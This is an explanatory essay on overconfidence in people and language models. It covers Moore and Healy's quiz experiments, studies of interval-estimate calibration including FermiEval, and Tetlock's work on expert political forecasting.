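Write a student's score as X = S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is her own luck or skill relative to others. Before the quiz, she expects S to be around m, with variance vS, and L to be around zero, with variance vL. After it she has a gut feeling about her score, Y = X + E, where E is an error with mean zero and variance vE. If all of these follow normal distributions, her best estimate moves from m towards her impression y by the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y:

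expected own score
= m + [(vS + vL) ÷ (vS + vL + vE)] × (y − m)
= w × m + (1 − w) × y, where w = vE ÷ (vS + vL + vE)

Her estimate is therefore a weighted average of the score she expected and the score she felt she got. If she expected a 5 and gives that expectation a weight of 0.25, her estimate will average 2 when her true score is 1, and 8 when it is 9.

The paper prints a different weight on the prior, (vL + vE) ÷ (vS + vL + vE). That can't be right for one's own score. If the impression had no error at all, this weight would still be above zero, whereas the paper's own text has the student believing such an impression completely. The printed fraction is the correct weight for estimating the average score on the quiz, and hence another person's score. Her impression tells her something about how easy the quiz was, but nothing about the other person's luck or skill, so the covariance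 is only vS:

expected score of another person
= m + [vS ÷ (vS + vL + vE)] × (y − m)

This always stays closer to the prior than her estimate of herself. Taking vS = 6, vL = 3 and vE = 3 gives weights on the prior of 0.25 for herself and 0.5 for the other person:

| Average true score on the quiz | Estimate of self | Estimate of other | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
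| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | +1 |

A student who learned her exact score would stop overestimating it but would still overplace herself. If she knows she got 9, she can't tell whether the quiz was easy or she was good at it, so she reasonably assumes some of both and estimates the others' scores at about 7.7. Her error is systematic only because the experimenters gave everyone an unusually easy quiz. For the same reason, Moore and Healy doubted that practice would help much, and the students' errors did not steadily decline over 18 rounds of full feedback.

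The data partly support the role given to prior expectations. Students relied on their expectations more when estimating another person's score, but hardly used them to estimate their own. Holding the student's actual score and the ease of the quiz constant, a prior expectation one point higher was associated with an estimate 0.08 points higher for herself and 0.28 points higher for the other person. An extra point in her actual score was associated with an estimate 0.86 points higher for herself and 0.31 points higher for the other person.

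The limits of the scale probably contributed as well. Scores on the hard quizzes averaged 0.71 and could not fall below zero, so a student who is unsure of her score has mostly higher scores to consider, which raises her estimate. She is less sure of the other person's score, so she estimates it even higher. This would produce much the same pattern on the hard quizzes without any prior expectation.

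The estimates also moved further towards the prior on hard quizzes than on easy ones. On hard quizzes, students' estimates of their own scores lay 17 percent of the way from the true score to the 5.36 they had expected, and their implied estimates of others' scores lay 46 percent of the way. On easy quizzes the figures were 6 and 20 percent. Moore and Healy suggest that people know more about how they did on an easy quiz. Most people can tell whether they have correctly named the capital of the United States, for example, but few can do so for the best-selling album of all time.

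The same logic applies to beliefs about risk, because the probability of a rare event is low, like a score on a hard quiz. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe they are at less risk than other smokers. Both findings can be true if people overestimate all small risks, and overestimate other people's more than their own. The theory explains less when wishes or nerves affect people's judgments. For instance, it doesn't explain why people lower their predictions of their own performance as a test approaches.

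### Too certain at every level of difficulty

Unlike the other two errors, overprecision never reversed. For each estimate, Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which the student had assigned a total probability closest to 90 percent. On average, these ranges covered 3.11 of the 11 possible scores and students assigned them a probability of 90.5 percent, but they included the actual score only 73.1 percent of the time. That figure was 55.1 percent for estimates made before the quiz and 85.6 percent for those made just after it. The students had some sense of their own uncertainty, since those who gave wider ranges for their own scores also tended to make less accurate estimates.

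The theory doesn't predict this. Someone who knows how unreliable an impression is, and updates on it correctly, will have ranges of the right width. In the example above, the standard deviation of the student's belief about her own score is √(9 × 3 ÷ 12), or 1.5. A range of 2.5 points either side of her estimate would therefore contain her score 90 percent of the time.

She becomes overprecise only if we add an assumption, such as that she trusts her impression too much. Suppose she believes that vE is 1 when it is really 3. Her range narrows to 1.6 points either side of her estimate and contains her score only about 67 percent of the time. But her overestimation also shrinks, because the weight on her prior falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and she now estimates a true score of 1 at 1.4 instead of 2.

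Consistent with this, Moore and Healy report that students with narrower distributions underestimated themselves less on easy quizzes and overestimated themselves less on hard ones. But a student who clearly remembers how she did will be both more certain and more accurate, which would produce the same correlation.

The sliders may have added to the students' certainty. Hu and Simmons (2023) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Having to give a full distribution usually made people more overconfident, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They think this happens because filling in a distribution reinforces what a person already believes.

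### Language models take the quiz

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, adapted Moore and Healy's experiment for three models from 2024: Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used nine sets of multiple-choice questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models gave a single estimate of their score, not a distribution over possible scores, so the study can't measure overprecision.

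The researchers compared several ways of asking, and three matter most here. In the first, the model answered one question and stated its confidence in that answer. In the second, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right, which is closest to what the students did. The third was the researchers' own method, answer-free confidence estimation, which uses two separate prompts. In one, the model answers ten questions, giving only the letters. In the other, it sees the same ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. The students never made an estimate like that, because they made their first predictions before seeing the questions.

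The table shows the study's ECE figures in percentage points, averaged separately over its three expert sets and over its high-school and college biology sets. On the biology sets, the models got between 87 and 96 percent of the questions right.

| | Expert sets: single answers | Expert sets: total, after answering | Expert sets: total, answer-free | Easy biology: single answers | Easy biology: total, after answering | Easy biology: total, answer-free |
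|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 39 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49 | 50 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 28 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

On expert questions, the answer-free estimates cut the error by more than half compared with confidence in single answers. On easy biology, they made it several times larger for Llama and Claude, because these models now underestimated themselves. Part of the gain on hard questions therefore comes from giving lower numbers everywhere. Over all nine sets, the answer-free method still had the lowest average ECE for each model. (The paper's text credits GPT-4o with a 58 percent reduction compared with single answers, but the figures for the separate sets show that this was Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43 percent.)

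When Claude estimated its score without answering the questions, its estimates also began to follow difficulty, so lower numbers can't be the whole explanation. When it estimated its total after answering, it got 24 percent of the expert physics questions right with an ECE of 65 points. That implies an average estimate of nearly nine out of ten, which leaves almost no room for higher estimates on easier questions. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the study's figures imply that Claude's estimates without answering averaged at most 43 percent on expert physics, where it got 27 percent right, and at least 77 percent on high-school biology, where it got 88 percent right.

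Xu and colleagues describe the confidence of Llama and Claude as relatively flat regardless of accuracy, which seems too harsh for these answer-free figures. They found that confidence rose most steeply with accuracy in GPT-4o, though less steeply than in people. Moore and Healy's students raised their estimates by 0.88 points for every point their scores improved from the hard quizzes to the easy ones. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a related study by Wen and colleagues, in which larger models showed the human pattern of errors and smaller ones were overconfident throughout.

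Xu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the answers helps because, when the model has to give them, producing facts dominates its processing and it falls back on its usual level of confidence. The experiment doesn't test this directly. The two prompts also differ in wording, since one asks how many questions the model answered correctly and the other how many it can answer.

The researchers also tried the method on 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They report that GPT-4o got 36 percent right, made an average answer-free estimate of 25 percent, and had an ECE of 6 points. One of these numbers must be wrong, since the ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between the average estimate and the actual score. An ECE of 11 would still be a large improvement over the 42 points they report for estimates made after answering. However, an accurate estimate of the total score doesn't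 identify which answers to trust.

Much newer models also have a customary level of confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to identify the younger author of a text, and found that stated confidence was a far better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of about 5. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and was negative for three other models. This task is a severe test of whether confidence follows accuracy, because a model guessing an author's age may have few clues about which of its guesses are good.

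### Sure of each answer, doubtful of the total

If someone's item confidences are honest probabilities, they already imply an estimate of her total. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the separate probabilities:

expected total = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A person's expected score is the sum of the probabilities they assign to each answer being right, even when the answers depend on one another, as when several questions draw on the same history lesson. Yet people often estimate a total well below that sum. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues named this the confidence–frequency effect in 1991.

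In *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments* (Allwood and Johansson, 2004), students were overconfident about their individual answers but underestimated their total score. About a hundred Swedish students answered 80 two-choice general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence after each one, and at the end estimated how many they had got right. Their mean confidence per question was 70.5 percent, which implies 56 right answers. They estimated 48 and actually got 53.

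One explanation, from the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, is that rating a single answer makes people think about its content, while estimating a total makes them think about how well they usually do at this kind of thing. Moore and Healy point instead to overprecision, which inflates confidence in single answers but needn't raise an estimated total. Luck may matter too, because a student who guesses on 30 two-choice questions will get about 15 right and may forget to count those.

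The students also estimated the total score of a partner whose answers they had just gone through. They put their partners at 63 percent and themselves at 60 percent, though both scored about 66 percent. Rating themselves below their partners is underplacement, but Moore and Healy's theory doesn't readily explain it. If the students' low estimates of themselves came from low expectations, their estimates of their partners should have been lower still.

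Models don't show the gap consistently. Xu and colleagues report mean confidence for some of their tests, including extra tests on smaller models, which allows a rough comparison. The models answered the questions again for each method, so their accuracy differs slightly between the two. All figures are percentages.

| | Item confidence | Correct | Estimated total | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
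| People, general knowledge | 71 | 66 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 87 | 31 | 78 | 36 |
| GPT-4o, everyday search questions | 77 | 74 | 78 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, expert physics | 83 | 40 | 81 | 43 |
| Llama 3 8B, expert physics | 82 | 32 | 81 | 34 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, expert physics | 88 | 33 | 89 | 35 |

Only GPT-4o on SimpleQA had a gap of about the human size, and it still overestimated its total by 42 points. In the other four cases the two figures were almost the same. A habit of writing high numbers would produce this similarity, because both questions ask for a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 80 percent of cases when it had to give a numerical rating, 27 percent when it could decline to answer, and 14 percent when it used words. If that is the cause, a model that reports a total after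 answering is writing another high number, whereas the students may have been reflecting on their past performance.

### Ranking oneself against others

To measure overplacement, Xu and colleagues needed other test-takers to compare the models with, so they had the models play those roles. They told a model to answer as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they described someone of that kind and asked how many of the ten questions this person could answer. The models gave higher estimates for experts and lower ones for laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same whichever role they played.

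The paper calculates overplacement as the model's error in estimating the other person's score minus its error in estimating its own, the reverse of Moore and Healy's formula. Where the paper reports overplacement towards experts, the model therefore placed itself too low relative to them. In Moore and Healy's sense, all three models overplaced themselves against laymen, and Llama and GPT-4o also overplaced themselves against a randomly chosen person. Claude's estimates for the random person were about right.

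The experiment shows that giving a model a role changes its predictions much more than its answers. It isn't good evidence that models misjudge other people, because the "layman" whose score counted as the truth was GPT-4o or another model playing a part, with its knowledge of physics intact. A real layman would probably do badly on graduate-level physics, so a low estimate may be a good judgment about real people.

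Demographic roles had a similar effect on Llama and Claude, which gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The paper contradicts itself on race. Its introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its conclusion lists them among the personas that made most models underconfident.

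The results by role also do not test Moore and Healy's most distinctive prediction, that placement reverses between easy and hard quizzes. That prediction depends on people knowing more about their own performance than about anyone else's. This is doubtful for a model, because its training data may contain far more about how students do on physics exams than about how the model itself does.

### Moore's comparison of people and models

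Don Moore has since designed two studies that give people and models the same task. He listed both on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask others to forecast their results. Neither study had public results as of early December 2026.

In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) set out to compare belief distributions with a known distribution, as in the LifeEval test by Michael and colleagues. Moore measures certainty by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from the centre of the distribution. Someone who puts 25 percent on a score of 6, 50 percent on 7 and 25 percent on 8 has a mean absolute deviation of 0.5. If the true distribution gives 20 percent to each score from 5 to 9, its deviation is 1.2, so the stated belief is overprecise.

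Asking for a whole distribution also prevents a common inconsistency in models, which is giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for their confidence in each of four answer options separately, the four figures added up to between about 135 and 315 percent on average, even though only one option could be correct. The total depended on the method and on who had supposedly given the answer. Moore and Healy's sliders automatically kept the total at 100.

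The second study, *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, closed to forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform on 30 November 2026. People and models guess how others answered survey questions, as in the television quiz *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own performance and that of others. This single task measures overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. If models know more about their own performance than about other players', Moore and Healy's theory predicts that they will rank themselves too high when the guessing is easy and too low when it is hard.

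## Ninety percent ranges that miss the answer too often

Moore and Healy's students were too certain of their quiz scores whether the quiz was easy or hard. Most experiments on overprecision use a simpler task. Participants get a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. Coverage is the share of these ranges that contain the true value. According to Moore and Healy, coverage for 90 percent ranges is usually below 50 percent.

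### Eggs, balloons and the stock market

The classic experiments are in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969. The participants, mostly Harvard Business School students, estimated quantities such as the number of eggs produced in a year. For each quantity they gave five figures. Three of these marked out a 50 percent range and its midpoint, and the other two were extremes, which the researchers defined differently for different groups. Lichtenstein and colleagues list the results in their review:

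| Instruction for the two extreme figures | Answers that should fall outside (%) | Answers that did (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent chance of lying beyond each | 2 | 46 |
| 0.1 percent chance of lying beyond each | 0.2 | 40 |
| Minimum and maximum possible value | 0 | 47 |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" | not defined | 38 |

The wording made little difference. Almost half the correct answers fell outside the values students gave as the minimum and maximum possible. The 50 percent ranges were also too narrow, containing the correct answer only about a third of the time.

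Having relevant data doesn't necessarily stop people from setting their ranges too narrow. In a 1973 study by Thomas Brown, which the same review describes, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index and received years of past figures with each question. Their 98 percent ranges missed the correct answer 42 percent of the time. For 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by using the lowest and highest past figures as their range.

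Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges around figures such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They considered whether ranges that vary in width could miss the answer too often even if their average width was right. Suppose a judge's errors follow a normal distribution, and half of her 90 percent ranges are half as wide as they should be while the rest are one and a half times as wide. The narrow ones will hold the answer 59 percent of the time and the wide ones 99 percent, for an average of 79 percent. Soll and Klayman accept that this can happen, but they mainly found that the ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as necessary. A 90 percent range that narrow would hold the answer 49 percent of the time, which is close to the usual result.

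In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) studied the question outside the laboratory. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below the low one and a 1-in-10 chance that it would exceed the high one. Together these make an 80 percent range. Across 13,346 forecasts, the actual return fell inside the range 36.3 percent of the time.

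The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, from −2.7 to 11.8 percent. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80 percent of one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. If returns are roughly normal, a correctly centred range about a third as wide as it should be will contain the outcome 34 percent of the time, so the narrowness of the ranges explains almost all of the shortfall. The return fell below the range about as often as above it (30.5 and 33.2 percent), so optimism doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers also asked the executives how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually. The size of their errors had no significant relation to the width of their ranges, so poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either.

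The 13,346 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because the executives in each quarterly survey, 334 on average, were all predicting the same number. In early 2008, shortly before the financial crisis, none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the return. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of their coverage figure at 7.8 points after allowing for some of this overlap, so coverage is still far below 80 percent. Even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, coverage was only 59 percent.

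*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, found that executives' ranges contained the actual outcome 24 percent of the time in the surveys since late 2011. Many executives answered repeatedly, so the researchers could also see how they responded to a miss. On average, they widened their next range from about 12 points to about 14, when they needed about 41. They widened it by three points after a first miss and not at all by the ninth. If the widening fades evenly in between, someone who missed nine times in a row would still have a range of only about 26 points. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives learn from each outcome but start out so sure of how much the market varies that one surprise barely changes their view.

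### Why people's ranges are too narrow

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that when setting a range, people start from their best guess and adjust outwards too little, a process they called anchoring. If so, people who are instead given a value and asked how likely the answer is to exceed it should start from 50 percent and adjust too little, which would make them underconfident. Tversky and Kahneman reported data that fit this prediction, but Lichtenstein and colleagues note that the psychologist Gordon Pitz found overconfidence in that format too.

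Other psychologists think people give narrow ranges because narrow ranges are useful. "Between 1 and 100,000 kilometres" is a safe answer to the question about the Nile, but it would be little use in ordinary conversation. A comment on the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* summarises this view by saying that people state ranges narrower than their genuine 90 percent ranges. This would explain why Alpert and Raiffa's instructions made so little difference, since people would give the range they would use in conversation whatever the researcher asked for.

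If that fully explained the narrow ranges, people would know that their ranges were too narrow and would bet against them. Pitz tested something similar with six people, who divided the possible values of each quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely. A few days later, he offered them bets on the parts. Someone who had knowingly made the middle part too narrow should have preferred to bet on the outer two, but the participants strongly preferred the middle. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that people's beliefs are too certain, not just the ranges they state.

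The sampling account in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) attributes the error to how people use their memory. Someone estimating the population of an unfamiliar country recalls the populations of a few comparable countries. She describes this small sample accurately but treats its spread as the spread of all comparable countries.

A simplified version shows how much this would matter. Suppose she recalls n countries and uses the smallest and largest as the ends of her range. The country in question is just another draw from the same group, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order of size. Two of those places lie outside her range:

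coverage = 1 − 2 ÷ (n + 1) = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

If she remembers four countries, her range contains the answer 60 percent of the time, and if she remembers three, 50 percent. She would need 19 to reach 90 percent and 99 to reach 98 percent. Once she has used her most extreme examples, asking her to be surer has no effect, which is roughly what Alpert and Raiffa found. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) later ran four experiments, and the results fit the idea that people rely on a sample limited by short-term memory better than the idea that they store a picture of the whole distribution. Participants sometimes guessed values that they correctly identified, when asked, as the least likely.

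The account also predicts that the error depends on whether people produce a range or judge one they are given. If a fixed range contains 70 percent of comparable countries, it will on average contain 70 percent of a random handful of them. People who use a fresh handful to judge how likely the range is to contain the answer should therefore be about right, while people who produce a range will make it too narrow. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that participants were overconfident when they produced ranges, but that the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged how likely the same ranges were to contain the answer.

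Don Moore offers a more general explanation in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2023). He argues that any system that forms judgments, human or artificial, will tend to be too certain because it neglects ways it could be wrong, which are usually too numerous to consider. Relying on a small remembered sample is a special case, since the forgotten countries are possibilities the judge fails to consider.

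Overprecision isn't quite universal, though. When Pitz asked people about the ages of famous people, a subject they knew well, the middle third of their distributions held the answer 47 percent of the time, so those ranges were too wide. Some weather forecasters have given temperature ranges that contained the actual temperature almost exactly as often as they should. A general theory of thinking systems has to account for judges who know the subject well or have years of practice.

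### Language models answer in powers of ten

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test of the ranges models give for rough estimates. Its questions come from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and include how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Answers are given as powers of ten, so 11 stands for 10¹¹. The researchers asked small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at several confidence levels and scored those ranges on 500 questions. On average, the 99 percent ranges contained the answer about 65 percent of the time.

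The models' coverage hardly changed with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the right answer 63 percent of the time when it was prompted for 90 percent ranges, 59 percent for 95 percent ranges, and 64 percent for 99 percent ranges. Coverage was similarly low and flat among Alpert and Raiffa's students, at 54 percent for 98 percent ranges and 60 percent for 99.8 percent ranges.

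Some of the misses are probably due to errors in the answer key. One of the paper's sample questions is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state has an area of about 1.2 × 10¹¹ square metres, and a penny in a square grid takes up about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ square metres, so the answer is about 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would have been right, but the test would have counted a miss. Errors like this limit coverage at every confidence level, which contributes to the plateau, but they would have to affect about a third of the questions to explain all of it.

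Coverage alone is a poor target, because a model could reach 100 percent with absurdly wide ranges. Epstein and colleagues therefore also use an interval score, in which lower is better. If L and U are the ends of the range in powers of ten, and α is the chance of a miss that the stated level allows (0.10 for a 90 percent range), then

interval score = (U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from the answer to the nearer end, if the answer is outside)

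For the ants, the key gives 10¹¹ pounds. A model that answers "10⁸ to 10¹⁰" has a range two powers wide that misses by one:

at 90 percent: 2 + 20 × 1 = 22
at 99 percent: 2 + 200 × 1 = 202

The range "10⁷ to 10¹²" scores 5 at either level. Like the Brier score, the interval score rewards honesty. At the 90 percent level, moving one end outwards by one power of ten always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes 20 points if the answer lies at least that far beyond the original end. Widening the range is therefore worthwhile while the chance of such an answer is more than 1 in 20. The best range leaves a 5 percent chance that the answer lies beyond each end, so it is an honest 90 percent range.

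The scores also indicate how far the ranges missed. GPT-4o-mini averaged 237.6 points at the 99 percent level. Width can account for only a few of those points, so the rest implies an average distance between range and answer of about 1.2 powers of ten across all questions. Only 36 percent of the ranges missed, so the average miss was about 3.3 powers of ten, a factor of roughly 2,000. A few very large misses may account for much of this, because the test allows answers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

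These were small models, so the problem could have been limited to them. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the end of 2025. The models gave 95 percent ranges for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Between 9 and 44 percent of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43 percent, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed under 10 percent.

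These figures are hard to compare with the human ones because the stated confidence levels differ. If we assume that errors follow a normal distribution around zero, we can calculate from each coverage figure how much wider the ranges should have been. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's 43 percent coverage means its ranges reached 0.56 standard deviations either side of the estimate. A 95 percent range should reach 1.96 standard deviations, 3.5 times as far.

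| | Stated level (%) | Coverage (%) | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 50 | 33 | 1.6 times |
| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 98 | 54 | 3.1 times |
| Students, Alpert and Raiffa | 99.8 | 60 | 3.7 times |
| Finance executives | 80 | 36 | 2.7 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, FermiEval | 90 | 63 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, FermiEval | 95 | 59 | 2.4 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, FermiEval | 99 | 64 | 2.8 times |
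| Claude Opus 4.5, population statistics | 95 | 43 | 3.5 times |
| GPT-5.2, population statistics | 95 | 20 | 7.7 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, population statistics | 95 | 9.5 | 16 times |

The questions also differ, so small gaps in the last column mean little. But on this scale, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 look much like people. Ranges from both the students and GPT-4o-mini need more widening at higher confidence levels, because their width changes too little with the level the researchers asked for.

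The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably have a second cause. The finance executives' ranges were in about the right place, but many of the models' ranges weren't. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18 percent when the true median was 40 percent. A range around such an estimate can miss mainly because its centre is wrong. Unclear questions may also cause some of the misses. One asks what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without stating the cut-off for "extremely high". A careful judge would widen her range to allow for that, but a miss would be weak evidence of how much she knew about Germans.

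### A slice taken for the whole

Epstein and colleagues explain the plateau with what they call a perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has information about the full distribution of possible answers, but that each time it responds it works from only a slice of it and treats the slice as everything. The slice contains a share β of the total probability and begins at a random point. A 90 percent range then covers 90 percent of the slice, so in general

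coverage = β × (stated level)

With β at 0.65, this predicts coverage of 59, 62 and 64 percent at stated levels of 90, 95 and 99 percent. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage was 63, 59 and 64 percent. With 500 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of about two points. The fit is good but weak evidence, since β is chosen to match the height of the plateau.

The theory does make a prediction that doesn't depend on β. Because the slice moves, repeating a question should produce different ranges, and the outer ones should reveal the tails that any single response leaves out. Take the lower ends of many 90 percent ranges. Each lies at a position in the full distribution somewhere between 0.05β and 1 − β + 0.05β, with every position equally likely. The position that 5 percent of them fall below is

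0.05β + 0.05 × (1 − β) = 0.05

The lower end of an honest 90 percent range belongs here for any value of β. An analogous result holds for the upper end. Epstein and colleagues prove the result but report no experiment testing it.

The theory resembles the sampling account of human ranges. In both, the judge mistakes part of what she knows for all of it, and both produce a plateau. A plateau of 65 percent is about what the sampling formula gives for five remembered cases. The sampling account also ties the size of the sample to short-term memory, for which there is independent evidence, while the perception tunnel theory has no such explanation for β.

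The two accounts also differ on what happens when a judge rates a range that someone else has set. Suppose the range covers the middle half of the full distribution, so the correct rating is 50 percent. On the sampling account, the judge's ratings should average 50 percent. On the tunnel account, slices tend to cover the middle of the distribution. With β at 0.65, a slice overlaps this range by 0.47 on average, so the judge should give it 0.47 ÷ 0.65, or about 73 percent. Asking language models to rate supplied ranges would therefore help to show whether their error has the same form as the human one.

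### Changing the question

If people judge ranges better than they produce them, researchers can ask for judgments and derive the ranges from those. David Seaver and colleagues did this in 1975, in a study that Lichtenstein and colleagues review. One group named values to match given probabilities, as Alpert and Raiffa's students had, and 34 percent of the correct answers fell outside their 98 percent ranges. Another group saw five values for each quantity and judged the probability that the quantity exceeded each one, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people. Only 5 percent of the correct answers fell outside the ranges derived from these judgments.

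In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge published a method in which the judge spreads 100 percent of probability across bins that cover every possible value. In a dissertation on the method, Haran reports that it reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it. This fits Moore's explanation, since the judge has to look at each bin and can't forget the values far from her best guess.

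The bins and supplied values may also help simply because they show people roughly where the researcher thinks the answer could be, such as between 0 and 100 million. People may also put a little probability in every bin just because it's there. The method doesn't always work. Moore and Healy's students filled in full distributions and were still overprecise, and Hu and Simmons found that filling them in usually made people more overconfident.

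*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), by the statistician Andrew Gelman, suggests a correction that people can apply to their own ranges. Telling people to widen their ranges doesn't work well, he notes, because those who know about the bias may already have allowed for it. He proposes writing down a reasonable range without thinking about probabilities, multiplying its width by 1.5 to get a 50 percent range, and multiplying that width by three to get a 95 percent range. The factor of 1.5 comes from Alpert and Raiffa's finding that 50 percent ranges contained the answer a third of the time. When Gelman estimated the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady, his first range of 20,000 to 100,000 already contained the answer, 89,214, and the correction widened it to 13,000 to 150,000.

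For models, both FermiEval and the 2026 study of population statistics calculated the necessary widening from questions with known answers, which brought coverage on new questions close to the stated level. (The 2026 paper says that ranges had to become two to five times as wide, but its formula adds two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times as wide.)

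Epstein and colleagues also tried to get the whole probability distribution from GPT-4o-mini without asking for a range. They had the model reply with a single integer, the power of ten, and read the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens. To build a 90 percent range, they added integers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed 90 percent. The range ran from the smallest of these integers to the largest.

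| Stated level (%) | Coverage, written range (%) | Coverage, token probabilities (%) | Interval score, written range | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 63 | 85 | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95 | 59 | 89 | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99 | 64 | 90 | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage rose by more than 20 points at every level. The model's probabilities for a single answer therefore reflected more uncertainty than its written ranges did. Similarly, people's judgments of ranges they are given can be more realistic than the ranges they produce. However, only the prompt for written ranges allowed brief reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning may partly explain why those ranges were narrower.

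At the 90 percent level, the interval score got worse even though coverage improved greatly. The way the researchers built the ranges could explain this. Suppose the model puts 88 percent of its probability on 10, 11 and 12, and its next most likely answer is 2, with 3 percent. The range has to include 2 to pass 90 percent, so it runs from 2 to 12 and includes seven integers to which the model gave even lower probabilities. At the 99 percent level, the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, so the benefit of fewer misses outweighed the extra width, but one answer in ten still fell outside the ranges.

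## Experts and AI systems forecasting real events

Unlike a quiz question, a question about next year's election has no answer yet, so a forecaster has to judge how far to rely on what she knows. People in some forecasting professions have learned to do this well, but the best available evidence suggests that political experts have not.

### Political experts and simple rules

According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He wondered what "expert" meant if they could differ so much. He spent about twenty years collecting forecasts and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

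Tetlock's 284 participants advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and together they gave about 82,000 probabilities. Most questions had three possible outcomes, typically that something would stay about the same, go up or go down. The experts divided 100 percent among the three, both for countries they specialised in and for others. Tetlock then waited, often for years, to see what happened.

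On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who assigns equal probability to each of the three outcomes. Specialists hardly outperformed experts from other fields. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that the recent trend will continue, beat both groups, and more elaborate statistical models did better still. Outcomes that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 percent of the time, and outcomes they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time.

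Political leanings and years of experience predicted little about which experts did well, but thinking style predicted more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones and change their minds more readily. He borrowed the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. One plausible reason is that extra knowledge gives hedgehogs more material to support the theory they already hold.

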